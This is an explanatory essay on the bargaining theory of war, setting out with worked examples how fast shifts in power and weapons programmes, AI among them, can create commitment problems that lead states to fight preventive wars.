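# How rapid technological change alters the incentives for states to start wars

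## Why states fight when a deal would cost less

The bargaining theory of war, the dominant framework in the academic study of why states fight, starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Fighting kills people and wrecks the cities, farms and factories that the two governments are quarrelling over, so whatever the winner takes is worth less than it was before the war. If both governments could foresee the result, both would do better to agree to it in advance without fighting. Scholars who use the theory therefore treat a war as a failed negotiation and look for what went wrong with the deal. A new weapon, or a new industry that can produce weapons, may change who would win, how soon, and how much either government knows about the likely outcome. Some of those changes make deals harder to reach or to keep.

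According to Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025), scholars used to treat a state's desire for land, status or empire as a sufficient explanation for war. But such motives are more common than wars. When researchers counted all the pairs of states that could have fought, not only those that did, they found that most never went to war, including some with real conflicts of interest. Christopher Blattman makes the same point about 1914 in the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* (2022). Europe's leaders had already got through a British–French standoff in Sudan in 1898, Austria's seizure of Bosnia in 1908 and two Balkan wars in 1912 and 1913, all without a continental war. Nationalism and poor leadership were present each time, so they can't fully explain why war broke out in 1914.

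### The puzzle

The political scientist James Fearon gave the problem its modern form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In hindsight, both sides in any war would have been better off with the same final outcome and no fighting. This holds even when the winner gained far more than it spent, because it still spent something. Both sides also know beforehand that the war will cost them. An explanation of war therefore has to show why a government that expected to profit from fighting couldn't profit more from a deal.

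Fearon illustrates this with two people who can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth an average of $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less than that. Any split that gives both more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

Fearon agrees that the lack of a world government, which scholars call anarchy, makes force possible. Anarchy is often given as the reason states fight, but it doesn't explain why they would choose force when a less destructive settlement is available.

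### A pie, a probability and a cost

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, expresses the same idea in shares of a pie, which makes it easier to compare one danger with another. Two states, A and B, divide a pie of size 1. The pie can be territory, trade, influence or all of these together. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. War destroys a fraction d of the pie, so the winner takes only 1 − d and the loser gets nothing. On average:

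- war is worth p(1 − d) to A
- war is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to B

These two values add up to 1 − d, while the shares in a peaceful split add up to 1. The difference, d, leaves room for a deal.

Let x be A's share in a settlement. A does at least as well as by fighting if x is no less than p(1 − d). B keeps 1 − x, and does at least as well as by fighting if 1 − x is no less than (1 − p)(1 − d), which rearranges to x being no more than p(1 − d) + d. The settlements between those two limits make up the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is exactly d. (At the limits themselves, one side is indifferent.)

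Suppose the states are evenly matched, so p = 0.5, and war would destroy a tenth of the pie, so d = 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to each state, and any split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 is better for both than war. The two people with $100 are also evenly matched, but their fight would burn $40, so d = 0.4 and the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

If A is much stronger, with p = 0.8, war is worth 0.72 to A and 0.18 to B, and the range moves to 0.72–0.82. A gets a better deal and B a worse one, but the range is as wide as before. In this model, neither a lopsided balance of power nor an even one makes war more likely, though many people expect one or the other to. As Lake and Wan put it, power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

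The existing division may lie outside the range. Suppose A holds only 0.3 of the pie although p = 0.5. Powell calls such a state dissatisfied, because it would get more on average from a war (0.45) than from the status quo. B still has no reason to fight. It can concede until A holds 0.45 and keep 0.55 for itself, whereas a war would leave it with 0.45. Conceding leaves B better off than war by d, however large the concession has to be. So when both states know everything and the game lasts one period, there is no war, and an explanation of war has to add something to the model.

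The result depends on several assumptions. Fearon requires the states to recognise that p has one true value, but not to agree on what it is. They also mustn't prefer gambling to certainty. A leader who would rather toss a coin for everything than take a guaranteed half might choose war, and Fearon allows that Hitler may have been such a leader. *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), lists further simplifications: there are only two states, each acts as a single person free of misperception, whatever they dispute can be divided in any proportion, and one war settles the matter permanently.

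### How deals fail

Fearon found three ways in which rational states can miss a deal that both would prefer. One is private information, meaning what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. Both states want to avoid the waste of war, so they have a reason to share what they know. But a weak state gains by sounding strong, and a strong one may need to hide its plans for them to work, so neither can take the other's word. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but German leaders discounted it because Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

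A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a commitment as credible if adversaries believe that the state will uphold it. No court can hold a great power to a treaty, so each government has to judge whether the other will still want to keep its word in five years. They may fail to reach a deal even if they understand each other's strength and aims perfectly. In 1914, for example, Russia might have liked to promise that it wouldn't press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans once the Russian army had grown. Fearon thinks this promise was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

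Issue indivisibility means that the disputed thing cannot be split, so no ordinary compromise exists. If one side must get everything, no possible division falls between 0.45 and 0.55. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War, for example, was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which the two could not share. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing, because states can offer money or something else they hold in exchange for a concession. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Where states can't make such a trade, he suspects that the obstacle lies more in domestic politics than in the disputed thing itself. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because even a lottery for the whole prize would be better than war if both sides could be trusted to accept the result.

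Commitment problems can produce two kinds of war that people often confuse, and some authors call both "pre-emptive." A state starts a preventive war because it expects its rival to be stronger later, and a preemptive war because whoever strikes first gains an advantage. Fearon compares preemption to a standoff between two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. In his account, a state that launches a preventive war fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival can demand more, even though it may face no danger of attack. He judges preventive motives to have been more important historically, and cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's verdict that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

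### What technology can move

Secrecy and the lack of a world government are permanent features of international politics, so by themselves they can't explain why one dispute ends in war and another in a treaty. Fearon accepts this objection but answers that each mechanism also depends on quantities that vary from case to case, such as the size of a power shift or the cost of fighting. Technology affects several of these quantities.

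A change in state A's chance of winning, p, is fairly harmless on its own, because diplomats can redraw the deal to match. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the range of acceptable shares for A moves from 0.45–0.55 to 0.72–0.82. The speed of the change is more dangerous. If B, the declining state, can see that A, the rising state, will reach 0.8 within a few years, B also knows that A will then insist on at least 0.72, whatever A promises now. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all the main commitment problems, and that whether these shifts lead to war depends on their size relative to what war destroys.

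What states expect from a technology matters as much here as what it can actually do. Patell and Guest think it unclear whether advanced AI could ever give the United States the dominance that some writers predict, but they argue that foreign governments that expected this dominance might be tempted to act before it arrived. In the model, B's decision depends on the p that B expects.

New weapons can also increase the advantage of striking first. A state then needs a larger share of what is in dispute to accept peace, because it gives up more by not attacking. Fearon doubts that this often rules out every deal both sides would accept. He thinks it more likely narrows the range of such deals, which makes other obstacles to agreement more likely to lead to war.

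Technological change also affects how much each side can know, though the direction isn't obvious. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies the three explanations to a period of very fast AI progress, argues that faster change in the underlying technologies will probably increase the amount and value of private information. A government may be unsure how far its rival's laboratories have got, or which lines of research will lead to weapons. But the essay also notes that AI could improve surveillance and arms inspection, which would let states verify more.

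The final variable, d, is the share of the pie that war destroys. When evenly matched states would destroy one hundredth of the pie by fighting, both prefer a deal to war only if each gets between 0.495 and 0.505 of it. A small misjudgement could push a proposal outside that range. When war would destroy nine tenths of the pie, the range runs from 0.05 to 0.95. Cheap, precise weapons tend to narrow the range, and nuclear weapons tend to widen it. In the model, a more destructive weapon can therefore make war less likely, while making any war that occurs much worse.

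### What the model leaves out

The model treats a state as one rational actor that suffers the consequences of the wars it starts. Real governments make mistakes, and the people who decide on war are often not the people who die in it. Fearon set such explanations aside to work out the rational case first. He described leaders who enjoy a war's benefits while others suffer the harm as "very important empirically", and wrote in his conclusion that irrationality and domestic politics doubtless matter too. If leaders reasoned like the states in the model, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes make them lower their own estimate of their chances of victory, but Fearon knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis.

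Lake and Wan name the rationality of decision-makers as the major challenge to the theory, and new technology makes that challenge more serious. Two staffs of analysts may have the same facts about an untested weapon and still disagree about what it would do in battle. Fearon treats such disagreement as bounded rationality, which he finds entirely plausible but leaves out of his strict account. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* adds that leaders in a period of very fast change would have no record of similar situations to learn from and would often decide under stress.

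If leaders escape the costs of war, there may be no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, even when the leaders calculate perfectly. In Powell's model of this, state A is ruled by a faction that cares about keeping power. The example here uses p = 0.5 and d = 0.1 as before, and the other numbers are illustrative. Whoever rules A keeps four fifths of what the state has and gives the other faction one fifth. The ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if it signs a settlement, and a 90% chance if it fights and wins.

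A settlement that gives A a share x is then worth (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2)x = 0.5x to the faction. War is worth 0.45 × 0.74, or about 0.33, because victory makes the faction much more secure. The faction will therefore refuse any settlement that gives A less than about 0.67, but B will concede at most 0.55. No deal satisfies both, even though each state as a whole would gain from one.

National pride changes which outcomes people will tolerate. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* treats it as a contributing factor that can't explain a war alone, because leaders may refuse to trade away any sovereignty, even where a safe agreement requires it. In Blattman's account of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Putin did not have to weigh the interests of the soldiers and citizens who would suffer, wanted a glorious legacy, and heard too little bad news from his advisers. Ukrainians refused serious limits on their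 sovereignty although they looked weaker. But Blattman doesn't think these factors were enough to cause the war. In his view, uncertainty about each side's strength and the prospect of a better-armed Ukraine had already left few workable compromises, so a leader's errors and ambitions could be enough to start a war.

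## Attacking before a rival grows stronger

A state that expects to become stronger has good reason to make concessions to keep the peace in the meantime, because it gains by waiting and an attack would hurt it most while it is still weak. Its declining rival would usually prefer concessions to a war. Writers on preventive war argued that a declining state should fight while it still can, but Fearon noted that they rarely asked whether the two states could strike a bargain, perhaps one spread over many years, that would leave both better off than a war would.

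He concluded that such bargains exist but run into a commitment problem. The rising state can promise terms for later years, but by then it will be strong enough to renegotiate them.

### Why payment today may not be enough

Suppose two evenly matched states, again with p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, divide a new pie every year. Next year A's chance of winning a war will rise to 0.8 and stay there. If the states fight, the winner takes every pie from then on, but each is a tenth smaller than it would have been.

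If B attacks now, it can expect an average of 0.45 of each year's pie. If it waits, the most A can give it this year is the whole pie. From next year, A could get 0.72 a year by fighting, so it won't accept less, and B will get at most 0.28. Even if A sincerely promises B half of every future pie, B can enforce that promise only by fighting, and by then it would probably lose.

Whether B attacks depends on how many years follow the shift, because A's payment this year can make up for only a few years of smaller shares. If only one year follows, and B values a pie next year as much as a pie today, peace gives B up to 1 + 0.28 = 1.28 pies over the two years and war gives it 0.9, so B takes the payment. With three years after the shift, peace is still slightly better for B, at 1.84 pies against 1.80. With four, war is better, at 2.25 pies against 2.12.

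Patience makes this problem worse, because the more B cares about later years, the more it minds what A will do in them. In many other dealings between states, patience helps, because a government that cares about the future keeps its word now so that the other side will cooperate later.

B also has a commitment problem. Fearon observes that if B could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, A's growth would give A no extra bargaining power, and B would not need to attack now. But a war next year would be worth only 0.18 a year to B, and A knows that B would rather accept 0.28.

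In this story, B fears the terms of the later peace, not an attack by A. Fearon illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991. Even if Iraq had conquered Saudi Arabia after Kuwait, it would not have invaded the United States. In his reading, the war aimed to stop a single government from controlling so much oil that it could press the United States for concessions. That worry did not depend on Saddam Hussein's character, because with fewer competing sellers the price of oil would probably have risen whatever he intended. So a rising state may give its rival a reason to attack even if it convinces everyone that it does not want war.

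### Fearon's condition

In Fearon's many-period model, A makes a demand each year and B either accepts it or goes to war. A wins a war with probability p₁ in the first year and p₂ in any later year. The discount factor, δ, is how much a benefit next year is worth now. War costs B a one-off amount c, which the example below counts in whole years' pies. Once A is strong it demands as much as B will bear, and in the first year it can do no better for B than to demand nothing. B attacks when

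δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose that p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.8 and δ is 0.95, and that B would lose the equivalent of two years of the whole pie in a war. The left side is 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.26, and the right side is 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005. The left side is far larger, so B attacks, and its losses from war barely affect the decision.

The large cost of war matters little because B bears it whether it attacks or waits. If B waits, A will know next year that B wants to avoid the expense of fighting, and will demand correspondingly more. Attacking now only brings the cost forward by a year. At δ = 0.95, this makes a difference of 5% of c, or a tenth of a pie. Spread over all the years to come, the difference is only 5% of that amount per year.

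### Powell's cost threshold

Powell points out that a one-off cost also matters less the more patient the states are, because they value the future more while the cost stays fixed. For extremely patient states, the cost of war is almost negligible. Powell thinks it is perhaps more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction of the benefits, the d of the earlier examples, because that loss stays the same size relative to the stakes however patient the states are.

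In his version A's chance of winning rises from p to p + Δ after the first year. By fighting at once, B can secure (1 − p)(1 − d) a year. After the shift A can secure (p + Δ)(1 − d) a year by fighting, so B can keep at most what is left. If both states are very patient, the single year before the shift counts for almost nothing, and B attacks when

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)

Moving A's share to the left side gives (1 + Δ)(1 − d) > 1, which simplifies to

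Δ(1 − d) > d

The shift therefore has to exceed the cost threshold, d/(1 − d). In the running example, the threshold is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the shift of 0.3 is well above it. B can secure 0.45 of the pie each year by fighting now, and A can secure 0.72 by fighting later. These shares add up to 1.17, which is more than the one pie available each year.

The threshold does not depend on the starting balance, p. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 is as dangerous in this model as one from 0.5 to 0.8, so the shift can lead to war even if it leaves A weaker than B. The risk depends on how far A's chance of winning will rise compared with how much a war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth of the pie, the threshold is 0.25. If it destroys three tenths, the threshold is about 0.43, and a shift of 0.3 no longer leads to war. If it destroys half, the threshold is 1, which no shift can exceed. This last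 case is relevant to nuclear weapons.

Powell lets B, the declining state, make the offers, so A gets only what it could secure by fighting and B keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Fearon lets A make the offers instead. If A did so after the shift, B would get 0.18 a year instead of 0.28, and a shift below Powell's threshold could be enough to cause war. So beyond that threshold, even the bargaining terms most favourable to B can't prevent war.

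Governments rarely know that a rival will grow stronger, so they have to judge how likely it is. If the states are very patient and indifferent to risk, the same test applies to the expected rise in p. A one-in-two chance that p will jump by 0.3 is an expected rise of 0.15, which is above the threshold of 0.11, so B attacks. A one-in-three chance is an expected rise of 0.1, so B waits. A technology that may well fail can therefore still provoke a war if its success would raise p enough.

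### How speed enters

In both models the whole shift happens in a single step. Real shifts take time, which gives the rising state more years in which to make concessions. The same reasoning extends to a gradual rise. Suppose p rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.8 over k years, with d = 0.1 and δ = 0.95 a year, and all values are expressed as shares of the present value of all future pies.

B can secure 0.45 of that total by attacking now. A can secure 0.72 of whatever remains once it has reached full strength in year k, and from today's viewpoint that is worth 0.72δᵏ. If the two claims come to more than the whole, no division of the pies over time satisfies both states. No wholly peaceful path exists, then, if

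0.45 + 0.72δᵏ > 1

| Years the shift takes (k) | A's later claim, valued today | Both claims together | Does the test rule out peace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.13 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.62 | 1.07 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.98 | No |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.88 | No |

A shift of this size makes peace impossible if it takes five years or less. If it takes six years or more, the test no longer rules peace out, but the peace may be lopsided. A would have to leave B about 92% of every pie until a six-year shift was complete, or 70% for a ten-year shift. New technology can therefore make peace impossible without making either state stronger in the end. If it shortens a ten-year shift to five, the rising state loses the years in which it could have made the concessions needed for peace.

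The five-year cut-off depends heavily on how patient states are. The test rules out peace only for shifts that take one or two years if δ is 0.9, but for shifts that take up to 26 years if δ is 0.99. When states value the distant future almost as much as the present, the speed of the shift hardly matters, and the test reduces to Powell's comparison of the total shift with the cost threshold.

Krainin (2015) similarly uses a model of long-term shifts to show that fairly slow but persistent changes in power can also cause preventive war. In the five-year example, p rises by only 0.06 a year, about half the cost threshold, so no single year's change would be enough to cause war, but the accumulated change is.

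Krainin also shows that a shift may cause war only after a delay. Suppose that p will stay at 0.5 for ten years and then jump to 0.8. B does better to attack just before the jump than to attack now, because waiting gives it ten years of peace without worsening its odds. A long peace between two rivals is therefore weak evidence that both will accept a coming shift.

Fast change can also lead to war by making peace more expensive. Powell describes how a state may fight because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose that two evenly matched states split a pie worth 1 each year, and each must spend 0.06 on deterrence. Peace then gives each state 0.44 a year, slightly less than the 0.45 it can expect from a war that lets the winner disarm. Deterrence is likely to cost more each year when weapons go out of date quickly.

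### Borrowing, handing over power and staying poor

So far, A could pay B only out of the current year's pie. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang question that limit in *War with Sovereign Debt*. A state with good prospects could borrow, like a firm that is short of cash but not bankrupt. In their illustration, the discount factor δ is 0.95, a war costs half a year's pie, and the rising state, A, has a 0.5 probability of winning a war after the shift. What A could win by fighting then is worth about nine years' pies today. If bankers would lend against that, A could offer B up to ten pies now instead of one.

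Loans prevent some wars in their model but not all. Interest reduces what A can afford to hand over, and lenders worry that A won't be able to repay if its rise doesn't happen. Large but unlikely shifts are therefore especially dangerous. A certain rise of 0.1 in p has the same expected size as a one-in-five chance of a rise of 0.5, but in the uncertain case four loans out of five might go bad. Krainin and colleagues give a nuclear weapons programme as an example of a shift that would be hard to settle with borrowed money. New technologies often follow this pattern, with a small chance of success in any year and a large effect if they succeed.

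The model also assumes that a state repays its lenders whenever it can, because a defaulter would lose access to credit, even though its promises to rivals are worthless. This is reasonable for a state that borrows regularly, but one strong enough to break agreements with its rivals might also default on its loans.

*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), a later article from the same project, tests the idea on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992 and presents evidence that higher interest on government debt made war more likely. This gives the idea some support, but lenders also charge more when they expect a war, so the link may partly reflect the risk of war raising interest rates.

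A could also give B some of its new strength instead of money. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains, and sometimes did, which reduced their incentive to attack it. This works only if the source of power can be transferred, and a skilled workforce or a lead in research is much harder to transfer than a province.

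Transfers of power can also create the problem they are meant to solve. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small Finnish islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press for more. Both sides clearly wished to avoid the war that followed, and Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to promise restraint may have contributed to it. Powell finds that a single concession is sure to cause war in his model only if it moves the odds by at least d/(1 − d), the same threshold as before. He thinks jumps that large are less plausible than small ones, which gaining a river or a mountain pass could produce.

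Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model a rising state that can keep the peace by leaving its own trade barriers in place. The barriers shrink the market that it and a declining state are competing for, so the declining state has less to gain from starting a trade war or a military one. The rising state gives up some wealth to avoid being attacked. Liu and Wen apply this to China, whose entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 removed barriers and, they argue, helped cause the trade war that the United States began in 2018. This is only one case, and domestic politics in both countries could explain much of the same history.

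### Germany and Russia in 1914

The First World War is the standard example of preventive motives among great powers. Russian military power was growing, and German leaders thought the trend was dangerous. According to Fearon, this fear was one reason they accepted a serious risk of general war in July 1914.

German and Austrian leaders could fear a stronger Russia without believing that it would attack. War would still have been costly for Russia, but greater strength would have let it follow a bolder policy in the Balkans and the Near East, where its interests clashed with Austria-Hungary's. The leaders feared that Russian support for the Slavs there would destabilise the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within. Austria would have had to tolerate some of this from a stronger Russia, and Fearon argues that Russia would have been tempted to do it even without any wish to conquer Austria-Hungary.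 A Russian promise of restraint would therefore have been worth little.

So far the case matches the model, but the destruction caused by war is harder to fit. If German leaders expected a war to destroy a fifth of what was at stake, the model explains their decision only if they also expected their chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. That condition is much easier to meet if they expected a short war than if they expected the long one that followed.

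Fearon doubts that the preventive motive produced the war. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's ultimatum to Serbia. If they had been set on fighting Russia before it was too late, they should have been disappointed if Russia backed down. He thinks fear of Russia's growth probably made Germany much more willing to gamble, and that other causes, such as each side's uncertainty about the other's resolve, turned the gamble into a war. He expects the same of other cases, and cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives rarely cause a war by themselves.

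Historians disagree about how much Germany wanted the war. Fearon acknowledges an important school, associated with the German historian Fritz Fischer, which holds that Germany's leaders chose it deliberately. If so, the preventive motive could explain more of why the war began. Germany's position was also more complicated than in the model. Abbink, Dong and Huang note in *Preventive Wars* (2022) that Germany was declining relative to Russia but rising relative to Britain, so it could worry about a rival's growth while its own growth worried others.

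The timing is also hard to explain. Germany did not attack Russia during the earlier Balkan crises. A model in which war comes late, as the feared shift in power draws near, is consistent with this, but it can't explain why war began in the summer of 1914 and not the year before or after.

### Evidence from other wars

Many large shifts in power ended peacefully. The United States grew past Britain between the American Civil War and the First World War without the two fighting, and Krainin and colleagues suggest that America's access to credit may have contributed to this peace. Graham Allison, cited by Abbink and colleagues, examined sixteen modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that twelve ended in war. That rate is high, but these cases involved open rivalry between leading powers, so they are weak evidence about smaller shifts or states with less to quarrel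 over.

Statistical tests cover far more cases, but leaders act on the power they expect a rival to have, and historical data record only the power it had. Bell and Johnson, in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), therefore built a statistical model to forecast future power and tested whether its forecasts were related to the outbreak of war. They found that a state was more likely to start a war against a rival when the rival's expected future chance of winning rose.

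The theory predicts this pattern, and looking at who started the war tests it more sharply than only counting wars. But a forecast made by researchers only approximates what a cabinet believed at the time. The result also cannot distinguish Fearon's explanation from the older one, because a state would attack a rising rival whether it feared a bad peace or a later invasion.

*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) compares twelve shifts among the great powers between 1860 and 1945 and argues that the declining state's military strategy determines whether a shift leads to war. According to Lee, war is likely if the state's army plans to win by rapid manoeuvre, but the shift will pass peacefully if it plans to wear the enemy down. In the bargaining model, a government that plans for a quick victory expects a low d, which lowers the cost threshold. Twelve cases are too few to rule out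 other explanations, but the pattern suggests that a weapon that leads governments to expect a short war could be dangerous even if it doesn't change the long-run balance of power.

*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) argues that a declining state's type of government affects whether it starts a preventive war. According to the article, declining authoritarian leaders had preferred preventive war, but no democracy had ever started one. Declining democracies made concessions to the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces, depending on the rising state's type of government.

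Whether democracies start preventive wars depends on what counts as one. *Putin's Preventive War*, which argues that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits the preventive logic, lists democratic Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt among the notable cases since the Second World War. The label is easy to apply afterwards, because most governments that start a war can point to something that was getting worse.

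### Preventive war in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers set the odds and the costs, so they don't have to guess what anyone expected. Abbink and colleagues had 230 students in Nanjing play a two-stage game for money. In each stage, a rising player offered a share of ten tokens to a declining player, who either accepted or fought. A fight at either stage cancelled any earlier deal, cost each player five tokens and gave the winner all twenty tokens from both stages. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage and a 30% chance in the second.

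Only the declining player could start a fight, so it had no reason to fear a later attack. Fighting at once was worth 11 tokens on average (20 × 0.8 − 5). The rising player could offer at most ten in the first stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second. A declining player who cared only about the average payoff should therefore always have fought at once.

For comparison, some groups played with a first-stage chance of 70% instead of 80%. Fighting was then worth nine tokens, which the rising player could match, so nobody should have fought. Other groups played with the 80% chance, but the computer carried out whatever the rising player had promised for the second stage, which should also have produced peace.

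Declining players fought in the first stage 56.6% of the time in the basic game, 41.0% with the smaller shift in power and 44.3% when promises were binding. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but much smaller than the predicted drop from always fighting to never fighting. They were larger when the rising player offered all ten tokens, the maximum. Declining players then fought 46.8% of the time in the basic game and 25.1% with the smaller shift.

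The players seemed to understand the commitment problem. When promises weren't binding, announcements about the second stage had no detectable effect on whether declining players fought. Ignoring these announcements made sense, because rising players who reached the second stage of the basic game offered less than half a token on average. Binding promises failed to bring peace partly because, in 42.2% of cases, rising players promised less in total than the eleven tokens a fight was worth. Declining players fought 31.8% of the time when promised at least that much and 59.8% of the time when promised less.

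Much of the fighting had nothing to do with shifting power. With the smaller shift, declining players chose to fight in two fifths of their decisions, although an offer large enough to prevent it was possible. Some may have been punishing offers they found unfair. In the basic game, many others cautiously accepted a safe ten tokens over a gamble worth eleven. The players were students playing for about ten dollars, so the experiment can't show how often governments would behave in either way. It does suggest that crossing a threshold makes war more or less likely, whereas in the model it determines whether war happens.

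In other versions of the game, letting the players exchange messages reduced early fighting, and so did keeping the same pairs together for all the rounds. Raising the cost of fighting from five tokens to nine almost eliminated early fighting, as long as the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage. Lowering the cost to one token made fighting more common.

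## Striking a weapons programme before it succeeds

Russia's growing strength before 1914 came largely from its population, industry and railways, and no Russian government could easily have stopped that growth to reassure Germany. A nuclear weapons programme is different, because a government has to decide to start one. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a rising state, A, that chooses whether to become stronger, and this choice can make peace easier to keep. If its rival, B, can see A begin a programme and would rather attack than live with the result, A has no reason to begin, because B would attack before the weapon was finished.

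In the running example, a finished weapon would raise A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. If both states are very patient and B makes the offers, A's yearly share of the pie would rise from 0.45 to 0.72, so the weapon is worth 0.27 a year to A. If B finds the programme and attacks in time, A can expect only the 0.45 it had before, minus what it spent on the programme. A therefore doesn't build the weapon, so B doesn't attack.

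A state can develop some weapons openly without provoking an attack. If a weapon would raise A's chance of winning by less than the cost threshold, about 0.11 in this example, B would rather accept it than fight. A knows this and builds the weapon if it is worth the price. War requires both a weapon powerful enough to be worth attacking and a programme that B might fail to detect.

### Attacking without evidence

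Suppose the programme costs A the equivalent of 0.1 of the pie every year, and B's spies and inspectors have a one-in-five chance of finding it in any year. A five-year programme would have only a 33% chance of going undetected. A 33% chance of gaining 0.27 is worth about 0.09, which is less than the programme costs, so A does not start it.

Searches would miss a two-year programme 64% of the time, which makes it worth about 0.17 to A if B attacks only when it has evidence. But B's decision also depends on what it expects A to do. If B thought A was certain to build, it would attack even after a search found nothing, and A would have wasted its money. If B thought A would never build, it would not attack without evidence, and A could build with a good chance of success. The only stable outcome is for A to build some of the time and for B to sometimes attack after finding nothing, so that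 neither can predict the other. Game theorists call these mixed strategies.

If B searches and finds nothing, it is willing to attack when the probability that A has a programme, multiplied by the shift of 0.3, reaches the cost threshold. This requires a probability of 37%, so when B attacks without evidence, there is a 63% chance that A had no programme.

Faster development gives B less time to search:

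| Years to finish the weapon | Chance that B finds the programme | Chance that B attacks after finding nothing | Overall chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 49% | 28% | 47% |
| 2 | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| 1 | 20% | 54% | 58% |

The last column includes attacks on programmes that B has found. These figures depend on the assumed costs, and real governments would not go from certain peace to a 47% chance of war because a project took three years instead of five. But the trend arises because a search that finds nothing is less reassuring when a rival could finish a weapon quickly, and that reason holds whatever the exact numbers.

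Mistaken attacks also become more common when war is less destructive. If fighting destroyed 5% of the pie instead of 10%, B would attack when it saw an 18% chance that its rival had a programme, and 82% of the attacks it made without evidence would hit a state that had none. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming.

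### Waiting while the danger grows

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, start with a programme that B knows about, though B doesn't know when it will succeed. Each year A gets the weapon with probability λ, and if it fails it tries again. They defend the assumption of repeated attempts for weapons that are worth much more than they cost, and for rivals that can't watch each other well enough to enforce a ban. As before, the most A can offer B is the whole pie until the weapon arrives.

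In the notation used here, B attacks when

δλ(Δ − c)/(1 − δ) > p + c_B

where c is what a war would cost the two states together in every later year, and c_B is B's part of that cost. The right side is the most that B can gain from one more year of peace, if A gives it everything. The left side is what B risks by waiting. With probability λ, it will be worse off by Δ − c in every later year than if it had fought.

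Suppose that p is 0.5, δ is 0.95 and each state would lose 0.05 a year from a war. A weapon that would raise p by 0.3 then leads to war if its annual chance of success is above about 14%. The threshold is about 29% for a rise of 0.2 and about 10% for a rise of 0.4. A rise of less than 0.1 never leads to war, even if it is certain, because B would lose less from it than the two states together would lose from fighting.

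With a rise of 0.3 at stake, B would tolerate a programme with a 10% chance of success each year, but would attack if faster research doubled that chance to 20%. If a technology also advances in larger steps, Δ grows and B will attack even when the programme is less likely to succeed.

Bas and Coe apply this argument to the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European ships brought muskets to Maori tribes on the northern coast, and these tribes attacked southern tribes that had none. The fighting lasted almost thirty years and, on some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe think the northern tribes attacked because they expected European traders to sell muskets to their rivals soon. This is plausible, but muskets also made it easier to raid for land and slaves, so the northern tribes might have attacked even if they had expected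 to keep their advantage.

The chance of success usually rises as a programme matures, so B may do best to wait until the danger is close, as it does before a shift that is far off. Suppose A has a 2% chance of success in the first year, and this rises by three percentage points a year. B will wait five years and attack in the sixth, when the chance reaches 17%. But by then there is a 34% chance that A already has the weapon. A state that lets a rival's programme succeed may have been willing to live with the result, or may have planned to attack later and missed its chance.

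This also gives A a reason to hide its progress, even when everyone knows that the programme exists. If B could follow every step, it could wait until A was about to succeed and attack then. If B can't see A's progress, it has to treat success as possible in any of many years, and may never feel that the danger is urgent. B can't rely on A's own statements, because A would claim to be making slow progress whatever the truth. Inspections can provide better evidence, so a state whose programme really is slow may invite inspectors to head off an attack.

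When a weapons programme can go from doubtful to finished in a few weeks, a rival state can no longer count on attacking at the last moment. It can attack early, while the programme is still unlikely to succeed, or wait and risk finding out too late. Faster development could therefore lead to more wars, more states being surprised by a rival's finished weapon, or both.

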